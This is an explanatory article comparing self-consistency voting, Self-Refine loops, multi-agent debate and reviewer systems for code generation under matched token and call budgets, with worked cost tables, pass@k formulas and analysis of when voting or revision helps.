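# Self-Refine, self-consistency and multi-agent debate for code generation: how they compare on the same model budget

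## What are the methods, and what does an equal budget mean?

A test-time method uses more computation on each problem without changing the trained language model's weights. The simplest method asks the model for several answers. Others have the model criticise its own answer, debate with copies of itself, or have its answer reviewed by further calls to the same model. Much of the early work used mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Programming is a natural next step because a computer can run a program and check the result. All of these methods generate more text than a single attempt, and extra text often raises scores whatever it contains. A comparison between two methods therefore means little unless we know how much computation each one used.

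### Contest problems and their tests

In competitive programming, people solve short algorithmic problems against the clock. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual format as five to ten problems, about three hours, and a server that runs every submission automatically. A problem statement contains a mostly irrelevant story, a specification of the input and output, limits on time and memory, and one or more worked examples. In one problem from the platform Codeforces, the program reads two strings and must decide whether someone typing the first, but pressing backspace in place of some of its letters, could end up with the second. The strings can be 100,000 characters long, and the program has two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory. A program that tried every combination of keystrokes would be logically correct but too slow to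 pass.

The worked examples serve as public tests, which a contestant can run as often as they like. The hidden tests decide whether the program is correct. There are usually few public tests, with an average of 1.7 per problem in the set that Li and colleagues held out for testing. Wrong submissions carry a penalty, so a system that has written fifty programs cannot simply submit them all. A candidate is any complete program that the model writes for a problem, and a selector is whatever chooses which candidate to submit. The selector can be a vote, the public tests, a trained scoring model or the model's own judgement.

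Two scores follow from this setting. Pass@1 is the probability that one submitted program is correct, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled programs is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate them. Draw n programs for a problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c programs that pass every test, and compute

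$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k programs that contain no correct one. With ten programs, two of them correct, and k = 5, it is 56/252, so pass@5 for that problem is about 0.78. Computing 1 − 0.8⁵ from the observed success rate of 0.2 gives 0.67, and this method underestimates pass@5 on average. At k = 1 the unbiased formula reduces to c/n. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), which trains several cooperating agents to write code, still uses the unbiased formula for its main score.

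Pass@k overstates the performance of a system that has to submit one program, because it assumes a perfect selector. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a model they trained for code, on 164 short Python exercises. A single sample solved 37.7% of the exercises, and at least one of 100 samples was correct for 77.5%. A selector that could not see the tests, and chose the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, solved 44.5%. For about a third of the exercises, the model had written a correct program but the selector chose an incorrect one.

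APPS is one of three collections of problems that recur in this literature. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues assembled it from open coding sites for *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021). It has 10,000 problems at introductory, interview and competition level, half of them for testing. The test problems have 21.2 tests each on average, but some have only two. One model's programs passed both tests on twelve of these problems, but eight of the programs were wrong.

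Li and colleagues' CodeContests dataset has 13,328 problems for training, 117 for validation and 165 for testing, split strictly by date so that no test problem predates the training data. They created extra tests by altering existing inputs and filtered out some problems, which together cut the share of accepted programs that were wrong from 62% to 4%. The tests still missed many slow programs, and 46% of accepted programs were either wrong or too slow for the real contest.

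*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) records each problem's release date, so testers can use only problems published after a model's training data ended. It began with 511 problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, published between May 2023 and May 2024, with about 17 tests per problem, and deliberately left out the hardest contests. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead drew on olympiad-level contests. Without external tools, the best model that year reached 53% pass@1 on medium problems and 0% on hard ones.

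Weak tests matter more for methods that try many candidates, because each candidate is another chance for a wrong program to pass by luck. When Li and colleagues checked 50 APPS problems that a small model had "solved" with 10,000 samples each, 60% of the accepted programs were wrong.

### Four families of method

Self-consistency is repeated sampling followed by a majority vote. Repeated sampling means drawing several candidates independently from the same prompt, with some randomness in word choice so that they differ. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method for questions with a definite final answer. The original procedure prompts the model to reason step by step, samples several lines of reasoning, and keeps the most common answer. Two correct programs seldom match character for character, so for code the vote is over the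 programs' outputs.

In a solver-critic-refiner loop, one call writes a program, a second criticises it and a third rewrites it. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gave the name to the version where the same model handles all three calls. The critic's prompt contains the problem and the latest draft. The refiner's prompt also contains every earlier draft and critique, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake, and it grows with each round. The loop stops after a set number of rounds, at most four in the paper's experiments, or when the critique contains a signal that no more work is needed. The last draft is normally the answer, even if an earlier one was better.

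In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model first answer separately. Each copy then reads the others' answers and writes a new one, and this step can repeat. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) mostly used three copies and two rounds, and found that the copies almost always converged on one answer. If they do not, a majority vote decides the final answer.

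Reviewer-based systems borrow from academic peer review. *MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Multi-Agent Review System in which an author writes a solution and several reviewers assess it without seeing one another's comments. Each reviewer returns a decision to accept or reject, a confidence score and reasons. A meta-reviewer reads the reviews, makes the final decision and, after a rejection, sends the author one consolidated set of suggestions. The revised solution goes back to the reviewers until the meta-reviewer accepts it or the rounds run out. Another system, in which topic specialists pass one program along in turn, has the same acronym, so calling this one "review system MARS" avoids confusion.

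### What to count

Two methods have an equal budget when they use the same model and the same amount of some resource, but researchers have not agreed on which resource to measure.

Model calls are the easiest to count, since a method's description usually specifies how many it uses. But they are a crude measure of budget, because one call may produce a full program and the next a two-line verdict.

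Another option is to count programs. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) studied models that fix their own programs after a failed test. They compared ten first drafts, each repaired once, with twenty independent samples. This count leaves out the model's explanation of what went wrong. They also repeated the analysis by counting tokens, the short words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, and found the same overall trends.

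A generated-token budget counts all the text the model writes for one problem, including critiques and messages that are later discarded. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, prefers this measure because it depends least on hardware and on how a provider stores or batches prompts. However, it excludes the text the model reads, which varies greatly between methods. Mirzaei found that when a model wrote eight solutions to a mathematics problem and then reviewed them to choose the best, it read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it wrote. With plain sampling and a vote, the model read only 0.22 to 0.37 tokens per token written, because each call contains only the question. Debate also involves a lot of reading, since every debater reads the others' full answers in every round.

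The price of a run is a weighted sum of its input and output tokens. Mirzaei expects ranking methods by price to give nearly the same order as ranking them by output tokens, reasoning that output makes up most of the price. That holds when output tokens cost much more than input tokens and prompts are short, but it is less safe for methods that repeatedly send long histories.

Elapsed time differs from all of these measures because independent samples can run in parallel, whereas a critique cannot begin until the draft exists. This advantage appears only if the samples are actually run in parallel, and published timings do not always reflect it. Wang and colleagues timed GPT-4o-mini on graduate-level science questions. A single chain of reasoning took 7.6 seconds and 677 tokens, one pass of self-reflection took 11.5 seconds and 1,597 tokens, and self-consistency took 29.2 seconds and 2,910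 tokens. Self-consistency produced a little over four times as many tokens as the single chain and took almost four times as long, as one would expect if the samples ran one after another. In parallel, they should have taken little longer than the slowest sample and finished before self-reflection.

A fair comparison must also give each method the same information. Execution feedback, which is anything learned by running a program, such as a failing test or an error message, uses few tokens and can help a great deal. Olausson and colleagues gave both sides of their comparison the full set of tests. This treats the two sides equally but gives them more information than a contest would, since only the public tests are available there before submission.

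### A worked example

This example assumes that a problem statement is 500 tokens long, a program with its reasoning takes 1,000 tokens to write, and a critique, review or meta-review takes 400. It leaves out the instructions in each prompt. It also assumes prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, with no discount for repeated text. These prices are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, not any provider's rates.

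Eight samples need eight calls. They write 8,000 tokens and read the statement eight times, which is 4,000.

Self-Refine with three rounds of critique and rewriting needs 1 + 2×3 = 7 calls. Together they write four programs and three critiques, or 5,200 tokens, and read 14,900 tokens. The first call reads 500 tokens. Each critique call reads the statement and the current draft, which total 1,500 tokens. The three rewriting calls read the whole history so far, which is 1,900 tokens in the first round, 3,300 in the second and 4,700 in the third.

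Three debaters who give first answers and then debate for two rounds need 3×3 = 9 calls and write 9,000 tokens. If each debater reads the statement and all three latest answers, including its own, every call after the first three reads 3,500 tokens, for a total of 22,500 tokens read across all nine calls. The number of calls depends on whether the first answers count as a round. Mirzaei counts nine calls for this set-up, but Du and colleagues label the first answers "Round 1" in their illustrations, which would mean their two-round debates took six calls.

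An author with three reviewers and a meta-reviewer needs five calls if the meta-reviewer accepts the first program. If it rejects the program, one call for a revision and four for a second review bring the total to ten. If the second review also ends in rejection and the rules allow only two reviews, the author revises once more and submits the result without further checks, for a total of eleven calls.

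| Method | Calls | Tokens written | Tokens read | Price (US cents) | Longest chain of tokens written in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight samples | 8 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 8.8 | 1,000 |
| Self-Refine, three rounds | 7 | 5,200 | 14,900 | 8.2 | 5,200 |
| Debate, three agents, two rounds after first answers | 9 | 9,000 | 22,500 | 13.5 | 3,000 |
| Review system MARS, accepted at once | 5 | 2,600 | 7,700 | 4.1 | 1,800 |
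| Review system MARS, one rejection | 10 | 5,200 | 16,800 | 8.6 | 3,600 |

The last column approximates elapsed time, assuming that independent calls run in parallel and that reading is fast. Self-Refine makes fewer calls than eight samples, writes fewer tokens and costs slightly less. However, it uses more tokens in total when those read count the same as those written (20,100 against 12,000), and it has the longest wait in the table.

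The number of samples to compare with Self-Refine also depends on which tokens count toward the budget. If only the tokens the model writes count, one sample uses 1,000 tokens, and three rounds of Self-Refine use as many as about five samples. If the tokens it reads count too, one sample uses 1,500, and the same three rounds use as many as about thirteen samples. The debate is equivalent to 9 samples when only written tokens count and 21 when both do.

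Real token counts may differ from these assumptions, but for generated tokens they are fairly close. In Mirzaei's measurements on mathematics, with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, seven calls of Self-Refine generated as many tokens as 4.8 to 6.4 single samples. Nine calls of debate, which Mirzaei ran only on the two smaller models, generated as many as 8.3 to 8.9. A model that reasons at length before every reply could change these ratios, since its critiques might then be as long as its programs. Token use is even harder to predict for methods that can stop early. In a review system, it depends on how often the meta-reviewer rejects, which has to be measured.

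### Why beating a single attempt proves little

If three rounds of Self-Refine solve more problems than one attempt, the critique may have helped, but the model also made seven calls instead of one. Seven independent attempts with a vote might have done as well or better. Mirzaei's smallest model correctly answered 70.1% of a set of school-level word problems with one sample and 80.9% with a vote over sixteen, without any critique, plan or discussion. A new method that scored 76% with as many tokens as sixteen samples would beat the single attempt but do worse than the vote. Mirzaei therefore compares each method with sampling on the same budget that the method was measured to use.

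The early papers only partly accounted for unequal budgets. To test whether Self-Refine gained only by producing more outputs, Madaan and colleagues had people compare its result with four plain samples from the same model. The judges preferred the refined version to all four. The check is useful, but four rounds of Self-Refine can take nine calls, against four for the plain samples, and human preference is a different standard from passing hidden tests. Du and colleagues included a majority vote among their baselines. On school mathematics, a single agent scored 77%, the vote 81% and debate 85%, each with a margin of error of about four points. With three agents, the vote needs three calls, while the debate needed at least six.

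*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) tested several of these methods on 105 LiveCodeBench contest problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A single attempt solved 77% and the review system MARS solved 82%, a difference of about five problems that could well be chance. MARS made at least five calls per problem, and the paper did not test five independent samples with a selector, so even a real difference would not show that the reviewing helped. Extra calls make an improvement more likely, by an amount that depends on the model and the task, but they do not guarantee one, since Self-Refine also used extra calls and solved the same 77% as a single attempt.

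The sampling baseline can also be set too high. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, the probability that at least one of seven independent attempts is correct is 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%. Comparing this pass@7 figure with the success rate of the single program that Self-Refine submits would be unfair to Self-Refine, since pass@7 assumes a selector with access to the hidden tests. The selector has to work without them, for example by using the public tests or a vote, and any tokens it generates have to count toward the budget.

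## How can programs be put to a vote?

Self-consistency in its original form needs answers that come from a fixed set. If $a_i$ is the final answer of sample i out of m, the vote in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* selects

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The term inside the sum is 1 when sample i ends in answer a and 0 otherwise. The method relies on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even when they differ, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. With 40 samples from PaLM-540B, a large Google model, voting raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave the sample produced 74.1%, so a plain count was enough.

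Programs do not come from a fixed set, and their text is a poor guide to whether they do the same thing. For example, one correct program may add the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, while another computes n(n+1)/2. In *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 438 LiveCodeBench problems, with ten candidate programs per problem. Grouping the candidates by text similarity solved 57.4% of problems on average, against 56.5% for a single attempt. Removing the candidates that failed the public tests and grouping the rest by behaviour solved 64.7%.

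### Voting on behaviour

In a vote on behaviour, the model first writes several candidate programs. The system runs each one on the public tests and discards those that fail. The model or another tool then generates more inputs. It does not have to supply the correct outputs, which would amount to solving the problem. The system runs every surviving program on all the new inputs and groups programs whose outputs match on all of them. It then submits one program from the largest group.

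Suppose a problem gives a list of at least one whole number and asks for the largest sum of any unbroken run within it. The public test is the list 1, −2, 3, 4, with the answer 7. A model writes eight programs:

- A, B and C are correct and use three different algorithms.
- D and E share a bug. They start their best sum at 0, so they print 0 when every number is negative.
- F considers only runs that reach the end of the list.
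- G adds up the positive numbers and prints 8 on the public test.
- H adds up the whole list and prints 6.

The public test removes G and H. The other six go on to five generated inputs:

| Input | A, B and C print | D and E print | F prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2, −1, 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4, −5, 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| −4 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| −3, −1, −2 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The groups have three, two and one members, so the system submits A, B or C from the largest group. With only the top two inputs, all six programs would have been in one group, and the system would have had an even chance of submitting a wrong one. D and E fail only on the lists of negative numbers, so the result depends on the generator including such a list.

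Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, measured how much the inputs matter by holding the candidates fixed and varying where the inputs came from. They used HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python exercises with extra tests. With Gemini 3 Flash, the vote solved about 86% of the exercises when it used only the examples in the problem and 89% with random inputs. It solved about 95% when a model wrote the inputs directly, and about 97% when the model first listed categories, such as an empty list or a sorted list with duplicates, and then wrote inputs to fit them. Three ways of counting the votes differed by at most 1.4 points on any one set of inputs. Ten inputs were enough to get most of the gain. Writing the inputs took about 500 tokens, compared with roughly 10,000 for fifty candidates.

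### When the largest group is wrong

Let p be the probability that a candidate is correct, and q the probability that it has the most common wrong behaviour. As the number of candidates grows, the share in each group approaches its probability. The vote therefore ends up right if p is larger than q, even if fewer than half the candidates are correct, and wrong if q is larger than p.

The table below compares two cases in which 30% of a model's programs are correct. In one, 20% of the programs make the same mistake, and in the other, 40% do. Both cases assume that samples are independent, ties are broken at random, and the remaining wrong programs all behave differently.

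| Candidates | At least one is correct (pass@k) | Vote is right, 20% share a mistake | Vote is right, 40% share a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 66% | 35% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 84% | 20% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 98% | 4% |

The pass@k column is the same in both cases. With 200 candidates, the model has almost certainly written a correct program, but in the second case the vote almost never picks it, and drawing more samples makes a correct choice even less likely.

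Public tests can help with such a problem because programs with the same mistake tend to fail the same test. One well-chosen test could remove the whole 40% group. But many incorrect programs still pass the public tests. In *GRAPHAHA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model 32 calls per LiveCodeBench problem. The model found a program that passed the public tests on 57.3% of the problems, but the chosen program passed the full tests on only 27.8%.

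Many samples can misread a problem in the same way, but work on selectors has often assumed that q is small. *CodeT* (2022) assumes that two wrong programs rarely agree by chance, and *UCoder* (2025) describes correctness as singular and incorrectness as diverse. This may hold for slips, but Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, found substantial agreement among wrong programs. Jiang and colleagues counted 119 cases in which a correct candidate existed but their vote chose another. These came from only 52 problems, and 34 of those recurred in at least two of the 18 combinations of model, reasoning setting and benchmark, a pattern that bad luck in sampling would not produce.

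Voting also gains little when nearly all the candidates agree. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the largest group typically held 38 to 48 of the fifty candidates, and the best voting methods scored within about two and a half points of taking the first valid program. Voting can help most when most of the programs are wrong but in different ways, which is more likely on contest problems than on short exercises.

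### What breaks the grouping

Invalid inputs can split the correct group. In the worked example, suppose the generator adds an empty list, which the problem rules out. A crashes because there is no first number to read. B prints −1,000,000,000, its starting value, and C prints minus infinity. All three are still correct, since no hidden test will contain an empty list, but they no longer match. D and E both print 0 and become the largest group.

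A stricter rule, which discards any program that crashes on any generated input, does even worse. Jiang and colleagues found that it solved between 39% and 77% of problems on two sets of exercises, where taking the first valid program solved over 90%. One way to limit the effect of a bad input is to score each program by how often its output matches another program's, summed over all inputs and all other programs. If a crash matches nothing, A, B and C each score 19 on the six inputs, and D and E each score 17, so a correct program wins again. *CoSPlay* (2026) treats an error as missing evidence, not as a disagreement. Cho and colleagues avoid bad inputs by extracting the limits in the problem statement, such as a list of 1 to 13 numbers between −9 and 9, and comparing programs only on inputs within those limits.

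Some problems accept several answers. One Codeforces problem gives a prime number and asks for two different divisors that leave the same remainder. For 17, 2 and 16 are a correct pair, and so are 4 and 8. Correct programs can therefore end up in different groups, and a public test that expects one exact output can reject a correct program before the vote. When Li and colleagues entered AlphaCode in real contests, they changed the example outputs of such problems to the most standard answer, and acknowledged that this gave the system a slight advantage. A more general solution is a program that checks whether an output meets the requirements, but the model would have to write that program correctly too.

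Small generated inputs don't reveal which programs are slow. Suppose C tries every possible run. It agrees with A and B on short lists, but a list of 100,000 numbers contains about five billion runs, far too many to check within a two-second limit. A random choice from the winning group would submit C one time in three. Jiang and colleagues submit the shortest program in the group, which is harmless on exercises without tight time limits but could favour brute force in a contest. Adding a few inputs of the maximum size, and counting a timeout as an outcome, would separate the slow programs from the fast ones.

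### What larger selectors add, and what they cost

AlphaCode used filtering and grouping in 2022 because it drew up to a million samples per problem, far too many to submit. Filtering on the public tests removed more than 99% of them and still left thousands, although on about a tenth of the problems nothing passed. Li and colleagues trained a second model to write inputs, grouped the remaining programs by their outputs, and submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a total of ten. This is easier than voting for one program, because the correct group only has to be among the ten largest. With 100,000 samples, grouping raised the solve rate of their largest model from 27.7% to 29.6% on the CodeContests test problems, a gain of about three problems. Besides the samples, grouping required a separately trained model and computing time to run the programs.

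*CodeT* has the model write complete tests, each with an input and an expected output. It groups programs that pass the same tests and ranks a group higher if it contains more programs and passes more tests. The expected outputs add information that inputs alone don't provide, but they can be wrong, and writing them uses tokens.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Large Language Models in Coding Through Multi-Perspective Self-Consistency*, added specifications, which are short functions that check whether an input is valid and whether an output satisfies the problem's requirements. Their method checks programs, tests and specifications against one another by running them. It then finds a score $f$ for every item by minimising

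$$\alpha \sum_{(i,j)} W_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2 + \frac{1-\alpha}{2} \sum_i (f_i - \varphi_i)^2$$

Here $W_{ij}$ measures how well items i and j agree, so the left-hand sum pulls the scores of a program and a test together when the two agree. $\varphi_i$ measures how much item i resembles others of its type, and the right-hand sum keeps the item's score close to $\varphi_i$. The constant α sets the balance between the two sums.

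Huang and colleagues compared the methods on CodeContests, using GPT-3.5-Turbo and 200 solutions per problem for each. A single attempt solved 2.6% of the problems, self-consistency 8.1% and CodeT 9.9%. Their own method solved 10.1% when it measured resemblance by behaviour, a lead over CodeT of less than one problem out of 165. A version that treated the public tests as known to be correct reached 11.9%, but some of that gain may come from the public tests rather than the specifications. Besides the solutions, the new method needed 50 specifications and 100 tests per problem, while CodeT had 500 tests. The comparison did not match tokens, so it cannot show whether the tests and specifications were worth more than additional solutions.

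In _S*: Test Time Scaling for Code Generation_, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) introduced S*, which debugs candidate programs and then compares them in pairs to choose one. It generates 16 programs and gives each up to two rounds of debugging on the public tests. It then groups the resulting programs. To compare two groups, it takes one program from each and asks a model for inputs on which they might differ. It runs both programs on those inputs, shows the model the outputs and asks which program is better. S* submits a program from the group that wins the most comparisons. Five groups require ten comparisons, each with one call to write inputs and another to judge, in addition to up to 32 debugging calls.

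On 511 LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-4o-mini solved 40.9% with one attempt, 46.6% with a vote over 16 programs and 61.3% with S*. The pairwise comparisons in S* probably account for less than half of its lead over the vote. In a separate test with eight samples and four models, Li, Cao and colleagues applied different selectors after debugging. On average, picking at random among programs that passed the public tests solved 53.8%, and pairwise comparisons solved 57.5%. Choosing by generated tests fell between the two. They report an average of 53.1% for generated tests and conclude that these did not help, but the four scores they list average 55.3%.

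*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that the public tests matter. It compares its own selector, DiffCodeGen, with a version of S* that has no public tests and therefore no debugging. DiffCodeGen obtains its inputs by fuzzing, in which a tool repeatedly alters the input to one candidate and saves the altered inputs that make it execute new parts of its code. It measures the distance between two programs as the share of inputs on which they differ, sorts the programs into two clusters, and submits the most central program of the larger cluster. The table shows the percentage of the same LiveCodeBench problems solved. The S* column comes from Li, Cao and colleagues, with 16 samples, and the three columns to its right come from He and colleagues, with 18 samples and no public tests.

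| Model | One attempt | S* | S* without public tests | Vote | DiffCodeGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 29.4 | 54.4 | 35.6 | 37.5 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 44.8 | 64.6 | 46.1 | 50.8 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 47.4 | 70.1 | 44.2 | 45.5 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.9 | 61.3 | 47.7 | 46.6 | 54.4 |

Without public tests and debugging, S* loses most of its advantage and falls behind the vote on all three Qwen models. Contests provide public tests, so it is legitimate for S* to use them, but a fair comparison would give them to the competing methods too. The vote's own score also varies between papers. For the 32-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues report 45.5% and Li, Cao and colleagues report 55.9%. In the earlier experiment GPT-4o-mini wrote the inputs for the vote, and in the later one each model wrote its own tests, which may explain part of the gap.

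DiffCodeGen's main advantage is that it uses fewer tokens. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it used 1.1 million input tokens over the whole benchmark, compared with 6.9 million for the vote and 27.2 million for S* without public tests. It also used about 1 million fewer output tokens than the vote and 0.6 million fewer than S*. It replaces model calls with a minute of processor time for fuzzing, plus a short model call when the problem asks for a function instead of a full program. In another experiment by He and colleagues, a model compared candidates in pairs instead of clustering them. This used about 100 million tokens and did better than clustering on candidates from two of the three models, but worse on those from the third. Mirzaei's experiments on mathematics compare counting votes with letting the model choose when both have the same token budget.

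### How much of pass@k a selector recovers

A selector can at best match pass@k, so a useful measure is how much of the gap between one attempt and pass@k it closes. In the experiments of Cho and colleagues, one attempt solved 56.5% of problems on average, their selector solved 64.7%, and at least one of the ten candidates was correct on 70.4%. The selector therefore closed about 59% of the gap. It needed no model calls beyond those that generated the candidates, but each comparison between programs could take a solver 15 seconds or more.

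Launer and colleagues found nearly the same share with more samples. On a later LiveCodeBench release, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 30.8% of problems with one attempt and 41.2% with a vote over 64 programs. At least one of the 64 was correct on 48.9% of problems, so the vote recovered about 57% of the possible gain. This somewhat overstates how well voting would work in practice, because the programs ran on the benchmark's own test inputs, though without the expected outputs. A real contestant would have to generate inputs, and some would be invalid or miss important cases.

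More elaborate selection methods also miss some correct programs. With o1-mini on CodeContests, S* solved 48.5% of problems, but would have solved 58.2% if it had always chosen the best of its debugged candidates. Some later systems, such as MARTI-MARS², train a separate scoring model to choose.

Cho and colleagues found that the share recovered varied widely between models. It was 88% for Llama-3.1-8B, which solved only 12.7% of problems with one attempt, and 26% for Qwen3-14B, which solved 83%. One possible reason is that many of a weak model's wrong programs fail the public tests, while a stronger model's wrong programs pass them and look more like correct ones. If so, selecting a correct program is hardest on the problems where a strong model still makes mistakes.

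## What happens when a model criticises and rewrites its own program?

A solver-critic-refiner loop changes the program, so it can produce a correct one even when all the earlier attempts are wrong. A vote fails in that case because it can only choose among programs that the model has already written. But the loop can also turn a correct program into a wrong one, which programmers call a regression. It raises the score only if it fixes more programs than it breaks.

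### The Self-Refine algorithm

Madaan and colleagues write the loop as three calls to a model M, where x is the problem, $y_t$ is the draft after t revisions and $fb_t$ is the critique of that draft:

1. Draft: $y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}}, x)$
2. Critique: $fb_t = M(p_{\text{fb}}, x, y_t)$
3. Rewrite: $y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}}, x, y_0, fb_0, \ldots, y_t, fb_t)$

Steps 2 and 3 repeat until a critique contains the stop signal or the rounds run out, and no step runs the program. Each p stands for instructions or a few worked examples. The critiques in those examples point to a particular part of the draft and propose a concrete change to it.

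A rewrite can fix a program or break it, as two programs from the earlier voting example show. The task was to find the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. Program D starts its best sum at 0, so it fails when every number is negative. If the critic identifies this bug and suggests starting from the first number in the list, the refiner can fix D. Program B starts at −1,000,000,000 and is correct. If the critic flags that number as arbitrary and suggests 0, the refiner gives B the same bug as D.

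The original Self-Refine experiments on code measured speed and readability, not whether models could solve contest problems correctly. In one, Madaan and colleagues asked models to speed up 1,000 programs that already worked. GPT-4 sped up 27.3% of them directly and 36.0% with Self-Refine. The content of the critique made little difference for ChatGPT, which sped up 27.5% with specific critiques, 26.0% with generic ones and 24.8% with none, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. In the other experiment, models rewrote 300 existing contest programs to make them easier to read, and GPT-4 judged what share of the variables had suitable names. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, points out that nothing checked whether the rewritten programs still worked.

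Self-Refine's closest test of correctness was school mathematics, which the models solved by writing short Python programs. Refinement raised ChatGPT's accuracy only from 74.8% to 75.0%. Its critique was "everything looks good" for 94% of its answers, but about 25% of all its answers were wrong, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of the wrong ones.

### Separate solvers, critics and refiners

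Each call in Self-Refine depends only on its prompt, so a developer can use different models as the generator, critic and refiner without changing the steps. The critic is the obvious one to replace. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 cases in which Self-Refine had failed to improve an answer to a code-optimisation or mathematics task. The critique put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The refiner mishandled a good critique in only 6%.

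*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a separate critic to guide a solver's revisions. In one LiveCodeBench example, the solver used a min-heap, a data structure that gives quick access to its smallest item. The critic found that the program read the heap incorrectly and handled queries slowly, and the revision used a max-heap instead.

A team of different models should be judged by whether it beats its strongest model working alone. Madaan and colleagues had Vicuna-13B, a weak model, answer the mathematics problems, and ChatGPT criticise and rewrite its answers. This raised the score from 24.2% to 40.5%, but ChatGPT scored 74.8% when it answered the problems by itself.

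### When does a revision help?

Suppose a share A of first programs is correct. A round of revision breaks a share b of the correct programs and fixes a share f of the wrong ones. The new accuracy is

$$A' = A(1-b) + (1-A)f$$

This exceeds A when (1 − A)f is larger than Ab, which means

$$f > b \cdot \frac{A}{1-A}$$

At A = 0.77 the fraction on the right is 3.35, so the loop must fix wrong programs at over three times the rate it breaks correct ones. The table gives the lowest fix rate that avoids a loss.

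| Correct at first | Fix rate needed if 5% of correct programs break | Fix rate needed if 10% break |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 77% | 17% | 33% |
| 90% | 45% | 90% |

A strong solver needs a much more careful critic than a weak one because it has more correct programs to break. In a CodeContests test reported in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, a model revised its programs using feedback from running them. It solved 7.88% of problems at first. Revision fixed programs on another 2.42% of problems and broke them on 1.33%, for a final score of 8.97%. Revision broke 17% of the correct programs and fixed under 3% of the incorrect ones, but the score rose because so few programs were correct to begin with. At a starting accuracy of 77%, the same two rates would lower the score by about 12 points.

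If each round of revision fixes a constant fraction f of the incorrect programs and breaks a constant fraction b of the correct ones, accuracy moves towards f/(f + b), whatever its starting point. Repeated revision therefore raises accuracy that starts below this level and lowers accuracy that starts above it. In practice the rates change between rounds, because the model fixes the easiest bugs first.

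*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) measured how often a model breaks correct programs and fixes wrong ones, using C++ programs that people had submitted to 20 contest problems. The model looked for bugs, edited the program and repeated this on the result for up to 100 rounds. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrote whole programs, with no randomness in its word choice, it broke 16.5% of correct programs per round in runs that began with a correct program. In runs that began with a wrong one, it fixed 10.1% of wrong programs per round. Over repeated rounds, these rates would move accuracy towards 38%. When the model could make only one small edit per round, it broke 29.3% of correct programs and fixed 2.3% of wrong ones, which would move accuracy towards 7%.

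This was a harsh test because both models were small and the prompt contained the program but not the problem it was meant to solve, so the model had to guess the correct behaviour. Self-Refine includes the problem in the critic's prompt, so its critic should flag fewer correct programs as wrong.

The model in this experiment also had no record of its earlier edits, and it often undid them. In one run it removed a "+ 1" from a calculation and put it back in the next round. Self-Refine keeps its history to avoid this, but doing so does not reliably help. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* studied GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in repair loops that ran the programs. Adding the full history did not raise the share of failing programs that recovered, and on competition-level APPS problems it lowered that share by 7.5 percentage points. About 49% of the programs that never recovered stayed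 identical for ten attempts when the model saw the history, compared with 38% when it saw only the critique.

Making the model more reluctant to edit does not solve the problem either. Wang-Lin and colleagues found a pattern in the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B that separated programs the model labelled buggy from those it labelled correct. When they suppressed this pattern, the model stopped editing, so it left every correct program intact but fixed none of the wrong ones. To improve its overall results, a model has to get better at telling correct programs from wrong ones.

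### Letting the program run

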